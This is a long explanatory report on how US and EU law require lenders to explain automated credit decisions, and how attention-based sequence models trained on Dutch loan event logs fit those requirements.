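# Explaining automated loan decisions: what regulators and banks require, and how attention-based sequence models measure up

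## Loan decisions, event sequences and the models that read them

A loan decision is a lender's choice whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. Lenders have long used credit scoring to help make that choice. A statistical model estimates from an applicant's records how likely they are to miss payments. Many newer models use machine learning, in which a computer fits the model to large numbers of past cases, and they may contain millions of adjustable numbers. Such a model can rank applicants well without showing why it scored them as it did. Lenders still have to give reasons, because United States and European Union law both entitle applicants to some account of an automated refusal, supervisors expect banks to understand the models they use, and employees have to act on predictions they did not make.

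People often confuse two kinds of model used in lending. A credit model estimates the risk that an applicant will not repay, while a workflow model uses the steps recorded so far in a loan case to predict how the case will continue or end. If a workflow model predicts that a customer will probably let an offer lapse, that prediction does not measure the customer's creditworthiness, and explaining one model's prediction does not explain the other's.

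### One application from submission to outcome

Much research on loan processes uses records from a single Dutch lender. The lender released one set for Eindhoven University of Technology's *8th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2012* (2012), which included a contest for analysts, and a newer set for the university's *13th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2017* (2017). In *brief event descriptions*, a forum thread from the 2017 contest, the lender's representative for the process explained what happens at each stage.

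A customer submits an application on the lender's website, or the bank opens one itself. Software makes a first assessment, or an employee does it by hand if a technical fault prevents that. If the result is negative, the case ends. Otherwise an employee phones the customer to complete the application, the bank assesses it again, and the employee draws up one or more offers if possible. A few days after sending the offer, the bank phones to ask whether the customer received everything, has questions and plans to accept. A customer who wants the loan returns a signed offer with a payslip, proof of identity and other documents. The bank checks these, asks for anything missing and makes its final assessment.

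If that assessment is positive, the bank pays out the loan (confusingly recorded as "pending"). The bank can also deny the application, then or earlier, if it does not meet the acceptance criteria. The case is cancelled if the customer phones to say they no longer need the loan or never sends the documents.

A bank uses a credit model when it assesses an application. The 2017 records include the customer's credit score with each offer, but not the model that produced it. A workflow model can make a new prediction after every step between assessments, mainly to help staff decide which customers to call and see which files are about to stall. The 2012 records show why a lender might want that. Bautista, Wangikar and Akbar (2012), in *Process Mining-Driven Optimization of a Consumer Loan Approvals Process*, calculated that staff spent more than 380 person-days on cases between the 23rd and the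 31st day after submission, and that the bank then cancelled most of the cases still open.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A refused applicant wants to know what counted against the application, so as to correct a wrong record or change something before applying again. The case handler, who phones customers and checks their documents, needs an explanation that helps decide whether to call again, revise the offer or leave the file alone. Handlers' work also varies. For example, *Stairway to value* (Rodrigues, Almeida and colleagues, 2017) found one large group of the Dutch lender's staff that set up applications and offers, and another that collected missing documents and finished the cases.

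A model validator, a bank employee who checks a model independently of the people who built it, uses explanations to find faults. For example, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Improved Modeling of Processes*, Velioglu, Göpfert and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify which loan cases the Dutch lender had marked as incomplete at some point. The models scored perfectly, but methods that rank the inputs by importance showed that this was because the event "incomplete" was itself among the inputs. The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, mostly wants evidence that the bank would catch such a fault. A short list of factors in plain words may satisfy the applicant but be nearly useless to the validator, who needs to see how the model behaves over thousands of cases.

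### Event logs and the Dutch loan data

A lender's computers record each step of a case, and the records of many cases form an event log. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, define an event as e = (a, c, t, D), where a is the activity (say, "offer created"), c identifies the case, t is the time, and D holds any further attributes, such as the amount requested. A trace is the ordered list of events in one case, ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩. A prefix of length m is the first m events of a trace, ⟨e₁, …, eₘ⟩, which are all the information available about the case when a prediction is made.

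Outcome prediction takes a prefix and estimates the probability that the case will end in a given way. *Interpretable and explainable machine learning methods for predictive process monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2025) describes how the developer labels each past trace with its known outcome and fits a model to reproduce those labels. The developer also chooses what counts as an outcome, so two models trained on the same log can predict different things. Velioglu and colleagues predicted whether a file had ever been incomplete. Sahatova and colleagues kept only accepted and cancelled cases, so their training data included no refusals by the bank.

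The two Dutch logs are named BPI Challenge 2012 and BPI Challenge 2017, after the contest. Bautista and colleagues counted the outcomes in the first, and Rodrigues and colleagues counted those in the second.

| | BPI Challenge 2012 | BPI Challenge 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2011 to March 2012 | applications filed in 2016, followed to early February 2017 |
| Applications | 13,087 | 31,509 |
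| Events | about 262,200 | 1,202,267 |
| Approved | 2,246 (17%) | 17,227 (55%) |
| Cancelled | 2,807 (21%) | 10,430 (33%) |
| Denied | 7,635 (58%) | 3,752 (12%) |
| Still open | 399 (3%) | 100 (under 1%) |

The 2017 log has 26 kinds of activity in three families: application states, offer states, and work items for employees, such as phone calls. The newer system also allows several offers per application (van Dongen, 2017, *BPI Challenge 2017*, dataset record), and the log contains 42,995 offers in all.

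The fall in denials from 58% to 12% does not show that the bank became more lenient, because the 2017 log seems to lack the early refusals. In 2012 the bank turned down 3,429 applications immediately, before any employee had handled them. Rodrigues and colleagues count 31,409 finished cases in 2017, all of which reached the offer stage. Gresch asked on the contest forum what a denial meant (*A_denied and O_refused*). The reply gave insufficient income as an example and added that the log's roughly 3,700 denials seemed too few, since the bank denies most applications before making any offer. A workflow model trained on this log therefore learns about people to whom the bank was already prepared to lend, and can learn about credit refusals only from the minority who failed at the document check.

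In the 2017 log, more cases fail through cancellation than through denial, and cancellation is usually the customer's act. According to Blevi, Delporte and Robbrecht (2017), in *Process mining on the loan application process of a Dutch Financial Institute*, the client triggers approval by accepting the offer and cancellation by not accepting it, while the bank alone triggers denial. Cancelled cases lasted 30 days on average, compared with 22 for approved cases and 17 for denied ones. In the 2012 log, cancellations jump at day 30, and Bautista and colleagues suppose that the bank has a policy of closing files when the customer stops responding. The bank may therefore enter a cancellation that results from the customer's silence.

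Credit standing can still play an indirect part. Blevi and colleagues found that the credit score had a significant effect on whether customers took the offer, and suggested that the bank might make more competitive offers to people with high scores. A workflow model that uses the credit score may therefore still be predicting the customer's choice.

### Why sequences, and how a transformer handles them

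The usual way to prepare such data for a model is a table with one row per customer and fixed columns such as average spending over three months, number of late payments and time since the last transaction. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, argues that building these columns takes much labour and discards information, especially free text. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) adds that someone has to repeat the work for every new source of events. A table also loses the order of events unless its designer adds columns to record it. A count of three calls, for example, is the same whether the calls came before or after the offer. The 13,087 cases in the 2012 log contain 4,366 different orderings of events.

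How much order matters depends on the task. Velioglu and colleagues removed the event that revealed the outcome from the 2017 log, then compared several models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On cases held back from training, a logistic regression given only single events, without their order, reached 0.813. With pairs of consecutive events it reached 0.979, and a small transformer reached 0.973. Order therefore improved predictions a great deal on this task, but a simple model given pairs of events did as well as the transformer. The stronger argument for sequence models is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance which pairs, windows or counts will matter.

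A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by letting each element draw on the others with learned weights. It first turns every event into a list of numbers, a vector; the model of Velioglu and colleagues uses 36 numbers per event. It adds information about the event's position, since the next step would otherwise ignore order. From each event's vector it then computes three more by multiplication with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for what this event is looking for, the key for what another event has to offer, and the value for the content that passes between them. With the queries, keys and values of all events stacked as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the central operation is

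softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of events, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors are longer. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 in each row. Multiplying the weights by V gives each event a new vector, the weighted average of the values.

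Suppose a case so far consists of a submission, an offer and a call, and the scores for the call are 0 with the submission, 2 with the offer and 1 with itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so about two thirds of the call's new vector comes from the offer. A transformer runs several such operations, called heads, side by side (six in the model of Velioglu and colleagues) and passes the results through further layers. For outcome prediction, it then reduces them to one number between 0 and 1. Researchers dispute whether the weights explain the prediction.

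### Where lenders use sequence models now

The published transformers at lenders are mostly trained on customers' transactions, first without any credit labels, for instance to predict the next item in a customer's history. Nubank's model, nuFormer, was trained on about 500 billion such items. Braithwaite and colleagues then fitted it to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later, and combined it with 291 conventional characteristics, including credit bureau scores. The combination raised AUC by 1.25% relative to the bank's previous model, about three times the gain of a typical upgrade there, and the bank now uses it in credit decisions for more than 100 million customers. In a smaller comparison, the characteristics alone scored 0.96% below the combined model and the transformer alone 2.83% below. The transformer therefore supplements the conventional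 characteristics, but its output is a string of unnamed numbers that a lender cannot simply copy into a letter to an applicant.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that the British financial company Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users and adapted to several tasks. One version is an ordinary credit model that predicts default within the first 12 months, with an AUC 12.4% above that of Revolut's existing model. Another, closer to a workflow model, predicts whether a customer who abandoned a credit application halfway will open a message inviting them back, with an AUC 20.4% above the baseline. Both results come from tests on past data, and Revolut publishes only relative gains. The two kinds of model can now easily share one set of learned numbers, even though their predictions mean different things.

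Burakov lists a similar model at Visa and one, trained on 15 billion transactions, that the British bank Starling plans to deploy in 2027. In lending to firms, *CADENCE* (2026) forecasts a business's next transactions as a basis for judging its cash flow, and PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Hand-built tables are still hard to outperform. On public data from 100,224 bank clients, Burakov's own transformer had an average AUC of 0.787 in predicting which products a client would take up, against 0.808 for 114 hand-built characteristics. Combining the two did better than either alone.

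Nubank, Revolut, Visa and Starling have not released their trained models, according to Burakov. Outsiders cannot check an explanation against a model they cannot run, which is one reason the Dutch logs matter so much to research on explanation.

### A case to explain

Jansen, an invented customer, asks the Dutch lender for €15,000 to buy a car. The steps in this example simplify the pattern in the 2017 log.

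| Phase | Day | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Application completed | 0 to 1 | application created; submitted; first automatic assessment; call to complete the application; application accepted |
| Offer made | 1 | offer created; offer sent; bank waits for signed offer and documents |
| Repeated calls to the customer | 5, 9 and 14 | three calls about the offer, with no signed offer in return |

On day 1 the credit model estimated Jansen's risk of default at 3%, well within the bank's limit, so the bank made the offer. By day 14 the prefix had 11 events, and the workflow model gave the case a 0.70 probability of ending in cancellation. The share of cancelled cases in the whole log is 0.33.

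A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model gives Jansen 0.70 today. It might attribute most of the difference from 0.33 to the three calls, or to the offer. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many cases, for example that calls after an offer generally raise the predicted chance of cancellation. Velioglu and colleagues wanted global explanations because they hoped to understand the process as a whole, but they note that attention weights are strictly speaking local, since a transformer computes them afresh for every trace. A handler working on Jansen's file needs a local explanation, because the global pattern may not hold for this case. The model might have responded to the terms of the offer and hardly at all to the calls.

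The handler cannot learn from either kind whether to phone a fourth time. The bank keeps calling because the customer has not signed, so a high number of calls will be correlated with cancellation even if every call helps. Blevi and colleagues studied the same process and advised the bank to contact customers sooner and more often after sending an offer. An accurate explanation of the 0.70 could point to the calls, and a handler who stopped calling because of it might lose the customer.

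## Principal reasons: what United States law requires lenders to disclose

A lender in the United States that rejects an application must be able to tell the applicant why. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and applies equally whether an employee or a model made the decision.

### The duty

Under the act (U.S. Code, *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*), a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the decision is an adverse action, the applicant has a right to specific reasons for it. An adverse action is a denial or revocation of credit, a change in the terms of existing credit, or a refusal to lend substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, requested.

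The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote. In 2010 Congress gave responsibility for it to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The section on refusals, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, sets the contents of the adverse action notice. The notice must be in writing and state what the lender decided, who the lender is, what the act forbids and which agency enforces it. The lender must either include the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. If the applicant is a business with revenues above $1 million, the lender must give written reasons only on request.

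A lender's explanation for refusing an application must "indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. It is not enough to tell applicants only that they did not meet the lender's internal standards or that they scored too low.

### Why Congress wanted reasons

The original act of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status. In March 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance, and added the duty to give reasons. The Senate report on the bill gave two purposes for this duty. Lenders who know they must explain a decision are less likely to discriminate. Applicants can learn why they were turned down, for example because of a recent job change or too much existing debt, and have a chance to correct any wrong information the lender relied on.

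Officials made the same case to President Ford before he signed the bill. In a memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *1976/03/19 HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the general counsel of the Office of Consumer Affairs argued that a duty to explain would give lenders an incentive to use only relevant criteria. It would also make applicants' existing right to inspect their credit files more useful, since they would know what to look for. Critics in Congress had objected to the cost. The general counsel replied that lenders already had to write to people they refused because of a credit report, so adding the reasons would cost almost nothing.

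*Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows how a notice can fail both purposes. Terry Fischl asked to borrow $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. The lender, GMAC, thought that his credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. In its letter to him, GMAC gave only the reason that "credit references are insufficient". The credit report it had used contained mistakes, including a current job listed as a past one, but GMAC marked the disclosure of outside sources as inapplicable. Fischl had to phone GMAC to learn more.

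The court held the reason misleading or at best too vague. From that letter Fischl could not improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. GMAC's better explanation over the phone did not repair the written one, and neither did the fact that its wording resembled an item on the Federal Reserve's model checklist. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider damages. (Fischl had meanwhile borrowed the $12,000 from a local bank at a lower rate.)

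### What the official comments require

The CFPB publishes official comments on each part of Regulation B. Comments 9(b)(2)-1 to 9(b)(2)-9 cover the statement of reasons, and 9(b)(2)-2 to 9(b)(2)-5 matter most for models.

Comment 2 requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe" the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read this as a duty to describe the model as it is, and tie it to the first purpose of the 1976 law. Having to explain a decision would not deter discrimination if a lender could name a harmless factor when the real basis was a protected characteristic.

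Under Comment 3, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The comment is compatible with *Fischl*. "Length of credit history" would have pointed Fischl to the right part of his record, whereas "credit references" could have meant almost anything, as a GMAC employee admitted at the trial. Still, the comment allows notices that help applicants very little. An applicant who reads "number of credit accounts" may not be able to tell whether the lender wanted more accounts or fewer.

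Comment 4 applies when the lender uses a credit scoring system, which evaluates applicants mechanically from a set of attributes. The lender must take its reasons only from the factors in the score and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the car lowered the score, the notice has to include "age of automobile", even though the applicant may not see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The lender also may not tick the nearest item on a standard form. For example, a lender that looks only at bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The court quoted this example in 1983, and it is still in the regulation's appendix, as reproduced on CustomsMobile.

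Each factor in these comments has a name. That suits a conventional scorecard, where each row is a characteristic such as income or length of employment, much better than a transformer like Nubank's, with its unnamed numbers. "Transaction history" would be a true reason, but probably about as vague as GMAC's "credit references". A lender using such a model needs reasons that are more specific but can still be named, and the comments give no guidance on how finely to divide a sequence of events into factors.

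They do not define "principal" either. Comment 1 sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender therefore has to rank the factors and decide how many to disclose, but comment 4 forbids leaving out any principal reason.

Three further comments deal with the way lenders combine models, rules and people:

- If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes that stage and an employee then refuses the loan, they must come from what the employee reviewed. In a borderline case, where the employee decides after an inconclusive score, they must come from both (comment 7).
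- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic denial, the lender must disclose that fact (comment 8).
- A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes lenders disclose up to four key factors (sometimes five) behind a credit score they used. That list does not replace the reasons for the refusal itself (comment 9).

Lenders can easily confuse the factors that lowered an applicant's credit score with the reasons for refusing the loan. A bureau's score might be low because of high card balances, while the lender, using its own model with that score as one input among many, refused the applicant mainly because of income. The list of score factors would then differ from the list of reasons for refusal, and the applicant should receive both.

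### Two ways to choose the reasons

Comment 5 lets lenders decide how to choose reasons but describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors with the largest shortfalls. The first uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

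Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 120. An applicant gets 20 points for credit history, 15 for card use and 40 for income. The total is 75, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 38 | 18 |
| Card use | 15 | 35 | 20 | 18 | 3 |
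| Income | 40 | 42 | 2 | 46 | 6 |

Under the first method, the reasons are credit history and card use. Naming income would mislead, because it fell short by only 2 points. Under the second, the two largest shortfalls are in credit history and income, because most applicants in this example also score poorly on card use. The comment expressly accepts both methods, but the first notice would lead the applicant to reduce card balances and the second to look for a better-paid job.

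The first notice gives the better advice here. Reaching the near-pass averages on credit history and card use would raise the applicant's total by 45, to exactly 120. Reaching the average of all applicants on credit history and income would add only 24, well short of what the applicant needs. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally for a comparison close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural contrast is with people who just passed. A comparison with an applicant far above the mark would include some differences that are irrelevant to qualifying.

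The arithmetic works because a scorecard gives each factor its own points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so there are no separate points to compare. The lender must first divide the score among the factors, for instance by a method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed, and then show that the division is accurate. There are several competing formal measures of accuracy, and the comments do not specify which to use.

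### The law at the end of 2026

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on credit decisions that rely on "complex algorithms". According to the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*, the bureau's position was that lenders using them must still give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal. The bureau issued a second circular on adverse action notices in 2023. It withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance.

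Lenders that use complex models still owe applicants reasons. The circulars interpreted duties already in the statute, the regulation and the official comments, and their withdrawal changed none of those texts. Lenders and applicants lost an explicit statement from the regulator that a model's complexity is no excuse. A lender arguing otherwise would still have to contend with comments 2 and 4.

The larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July. Under the old regulation's "effects test", a lender could break the law unintentionally by using a neutral-looking practice that fell more heavily on a protected group. The practice was lawful only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way. Under the amended regulation, the act contains no such test, and a neutral criterion counts as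 discrimination only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, is hostile to the rule but lists adverse action notices among the parts that the bureau left unchanged. The text of the comments on reasons, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, was the same in August 2026 as before. A lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, pending when the NCLC wrote, asks a federal court in Washington to set the rule aside, but not to suspend it in the meantime.

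Lenders must still send notices, but these may now be less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Before July, a notice listing a factor much more common among older applicants could have been a first step towards a claim under the effects test. Under the amended regulation, the applicant would need evidence of the lender's intent, which a list of four factors rarely provides. NCLC points out that the federal Fair Housing Act and several state laws still allow claims based on effects.

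States can also add their own duties, as Colorado will from 1 January 2027 under its amended law on automated decisions and the related state rules.

### A case at the back of the queue

The discussion so far concerns credit models. Lenders can also treat an application very differently because of a workflow model's prediction, and it is not obvious when this counts as an adverse action that requires a notice. For example, suppose a US lender had Jansen's file, with its 0.70 predicted probability of cancellation, and sorted open files by their chance of completion. Jansen's file would drop to the bottom, and nobody would make the fourth call.

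The lender has not taken adverse action as the definition is worded. It has refused nothing and has made an offer, and slower service is not a denial. What the lender owes Jansen depends on how the case ends. The categories in the Dutch logs are a poor guide to that, because "cancelled" can cover any of the first four endings below.

| How the case ends | Position under Regulation B | What a notice would have to explain |
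|---|---|---|
| The customer phones to withdraw | No notice | – |
| The customer ignores an offer on the terms requested | The lender has approved the application, so no adverse action | – |
| The customer ignores an offer of a smaller loan | Adverse action on the original request, with notice due within 90 days of the offer | Why the lender would not lend the full amount |
| The customer never sends the documents | The lender must send a request for them or deny the application as incomplete | What is missing, or that the application was incomplete |
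| The lender checks the documents and refuses | Adverse action, with notice due within 30 days | The factors that the employee or model relied on |

(In the third case, the lender can avoid a second letter by combining the offer with an adverse action notice.) The lender therefore cannot determine which duty will apply from a workflow model's prediction of "cancelled" unless the model's developer splits that label.

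The deadlines limit how long a lender can leave a file waiting. If the application is complete, the 30 days run regardless of its place in the queue. If documents are missing, the lender has 30 days to deny the application or write to the applicant. The letter must specify what the lender needs, set a reasonable time for the reply, and warn that the lender will not consider the application further without a reply. The CFPB's definitions also require lenders to use reasonable diligence in collecting information, which includes contacting the applicant promptly. A lender that sends the letter on time can probably choose which applicants to call. But if a prediction leads a lender to neither write nor call, the lender has broken the rules, however it labels the prediction.

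The harder case is an application that nobody reviews. The closest precedent is the Seventh Circuit's *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile Inc* (2004). Tonja Treadway wanted to finance a car through Gateway, a dealership that passed applications to lenders. Gateway read her credit report, concluded that no lender would accept her, and sent her application to none, without telling her. It argued that it could not have denied credit because it had no power to grant any. The court disagreed because Gateway had judged her not creditworthy and stopped there, which left her without credit just as a lender's refusal would have.

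The statute defines adverse action by what happens to the request, not by the lender's grounds, and even a denial for missing documents, which involves no judgment about creditworthiness, is an adverse action. I would therefore not put much weight on a lender's argument that its workflow model makes no such judgment, although this is a real difference from *Treadway*.

 A file that the lender shelves for good, after the customer has supplied everything, looks very much like Treadway's.

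By analogy with comment 7, the reasons in the lender's notice would then have to come from the component that the applicant failed. Jansen passed the credit assessment with an estimated default risk of 3%, so citing "income" or "credit history" would be false. The accurate reasons would be the inputs that affected the workflow model's output, such as the number of calls without a signed offer or the days since the last event. These would look strange in a letter, but comment 4 makes no exception for strange factors. The lender would therefore need a local explanation of the workflow model that is as accurate as the one it needs for its credit model.

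The ban on discrimination is broader than the notice duty. It covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", and the CFPB defines a credit transaction as every part of an applicant's dealings with the lender, including information requirements and investigation procedures. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, in the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, has the same definition. A lender that moved applicants down the queue because of their race would break the law even if they all eventually got loans.

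Those applicants would have trouble finding out. The judges in *Treadway* worried that, without notices, a dealer could throw away the credit report of every minority applicant and nobody would know. How a lender orders its queue is even harder to see from outside, since a slow answer has many innocent causes. If a workflow model moved older applicants down the list only because their cases had tended to take longer, and the lender did not intend that result, the amended Regulation B would not treat it as discrimination.

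## Meaningful information about the logic: what European Union law requires

A US lender must put the reasons for a refusal in its notice or tell the applicant how to get them. In the European Union, the applicant usually has to ask for them, and three laws determine what the lender must then provide. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. A new consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026. The AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence in all sectors, adds duties for credit models from December 2027.

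### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still decide this way if it is necessary for the contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant have a human employee intervene, express their own view and contest the decision.

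Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask the organisation that controls their data whether it makes such automated decisions about them. If it does, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information even if nobody asks for it.

For years it was unclear what this meant for credit. Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, which could argue that it made no lending decisions. "Information about the logic" might also mean only a general description of the system, with nothing about the applicant's case. The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, and scholars disagreed on whether the regulation contains a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed the role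 of credit agencies in 2023 and the meaning of "logic" in 2025.

### When a score is a decision

The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which holds data on about 68 million people. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind its assessment. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

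On 7 December 2023 the CJEU rejected the argument that only the lender makes the decision. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it concludes, carries out or ends a contract. Any other reading would leave applicants without protection, because the agency would have no obligations to them and the lender could not explain a score without knowing how the agency calculated it. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), such scoring therefore falls under the general prohibition in Article 22 unless one of the narrow exceptions applies.

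The rules on automated decisions clearly apply when a lender refuses almost everyone with a low score. It is less clear whether they apply when a case handler weighs the score against payslips and sometimes overrules it. The court considered a score from an outside agency, but its reasoning seems to apply equally to a bank's own credit model if the handler only confirms the model's output.

### The ten-euro phone contract

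In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) found her creditworthiness too low. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the court found that she could not work out from this how the score was produced.

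The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing CK's final judgment, refused to do so. It decided that D&B had already done enough, although D&B had added nothing since the judgment. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court of Vienna asked an expert what D&B had to hand over. The expert listed the data about CK behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check D&B's information.

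The information that D&B gave CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU how much a person must be told for the information to count as meaningful, whether she must be able to verify it, and what happens if the answer contains trade secrets or other people's data.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The court reasoned that the right is meant to let people comment on a decision and contest it, which they cannot sensibly do without understanding the reasons for it. It described a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in that person's case.

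A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every computing step does not meet this duty, because neither gives the concise and intelligible information the GDPR requires. An organisation that uses a complex model must still make clear which of the person's data it used and, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The judges said a national court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

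Researchers call such a statement a counterfactual. For the applicant who scored 75 on a scorecard with a pass mark of 120, a US notice could list only "credit history" and "card use". A counterfactual might add that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had four more years of credit history and half the card balance. The applicant can act on this, and anyone with access to the model can test it by entering the changed data and checking whether the model approves the loan. However, many different changes may reverse the same refusal, so it is still unclear which one to report. With a sequence of events, it is also unclear what counts as a change. Deleting a call, moving it to another day and adding a signature are all possibilities, and some changes produce cases that could never occur, such as an applicant accepting an offer that the bank never made.

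The CJEU's ruling only partly improved CK's ability to verify the answer. The opening words of Article 15(1) give her the right to see the data about herself, including the profile that led to the refusal, so she can check those. D&B must also explain why the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result it had given her. But the CJEU did not grant her access to the expert's list of other people's scores.

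An organisation that believes its answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court rather than simply refuse. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant gets to see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case. The applicant may still never see the formula, and checking the organisation's account then depends on an authority that can understand the model.

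The ruling's phrase "actually applied" matters most for choosing an explanation method. Like the US comment that reasons must accurately describe the factors considered, it rules out plausible explanations that misdescribe what the model did. Neither the CJEU nor the US regulator has said how to measure accuracy.

### Human intervention in consumer credit

The GDPR right depends on an argument about who or what really decided. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new consumer credit directive, largely avoids that argument. Under Article 18(8), it is enough that the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. A handler's signature at the end therefore makes no difference. The consumer can request human intervention from the lender, which consists of

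- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision;
- the chance to put their own point of view;
- a review of the assessment and of the decision on the loan.

Borrowers can use this right even if they got the loan. If the lender refuses, Article 18(9) requires it to tell the borrower without delay and to mention any automated processing, the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. The lender does not have to give its reasons unprompted. Article 18 also does not specify how thorough the human review must be, and the right does little for the borrower if the reviewer simply confirms the model's output.

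The directive also limits the information a lender may consider, which the GDPR does only in general terms. The information must concern income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and must be relevant, accurate and proportionate to the loan. Lenders may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, use social networks as an outside source, or rely on credit history alone. They may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the agreement's obligations.

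A directive, unlike a regulation, needs national laws to put it into effect. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023), member states had to pass these laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. Most missed the first deadline, and early in 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27 states, as the Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* reported. On 1 October it moved to the next stage of the infringement procedure against the sixteen that had still not reported fully transposing the directive: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. They had two months to respond, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026), and that period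 ended at the start of December. The Commission can now take them to the CJEU and ask for fines.

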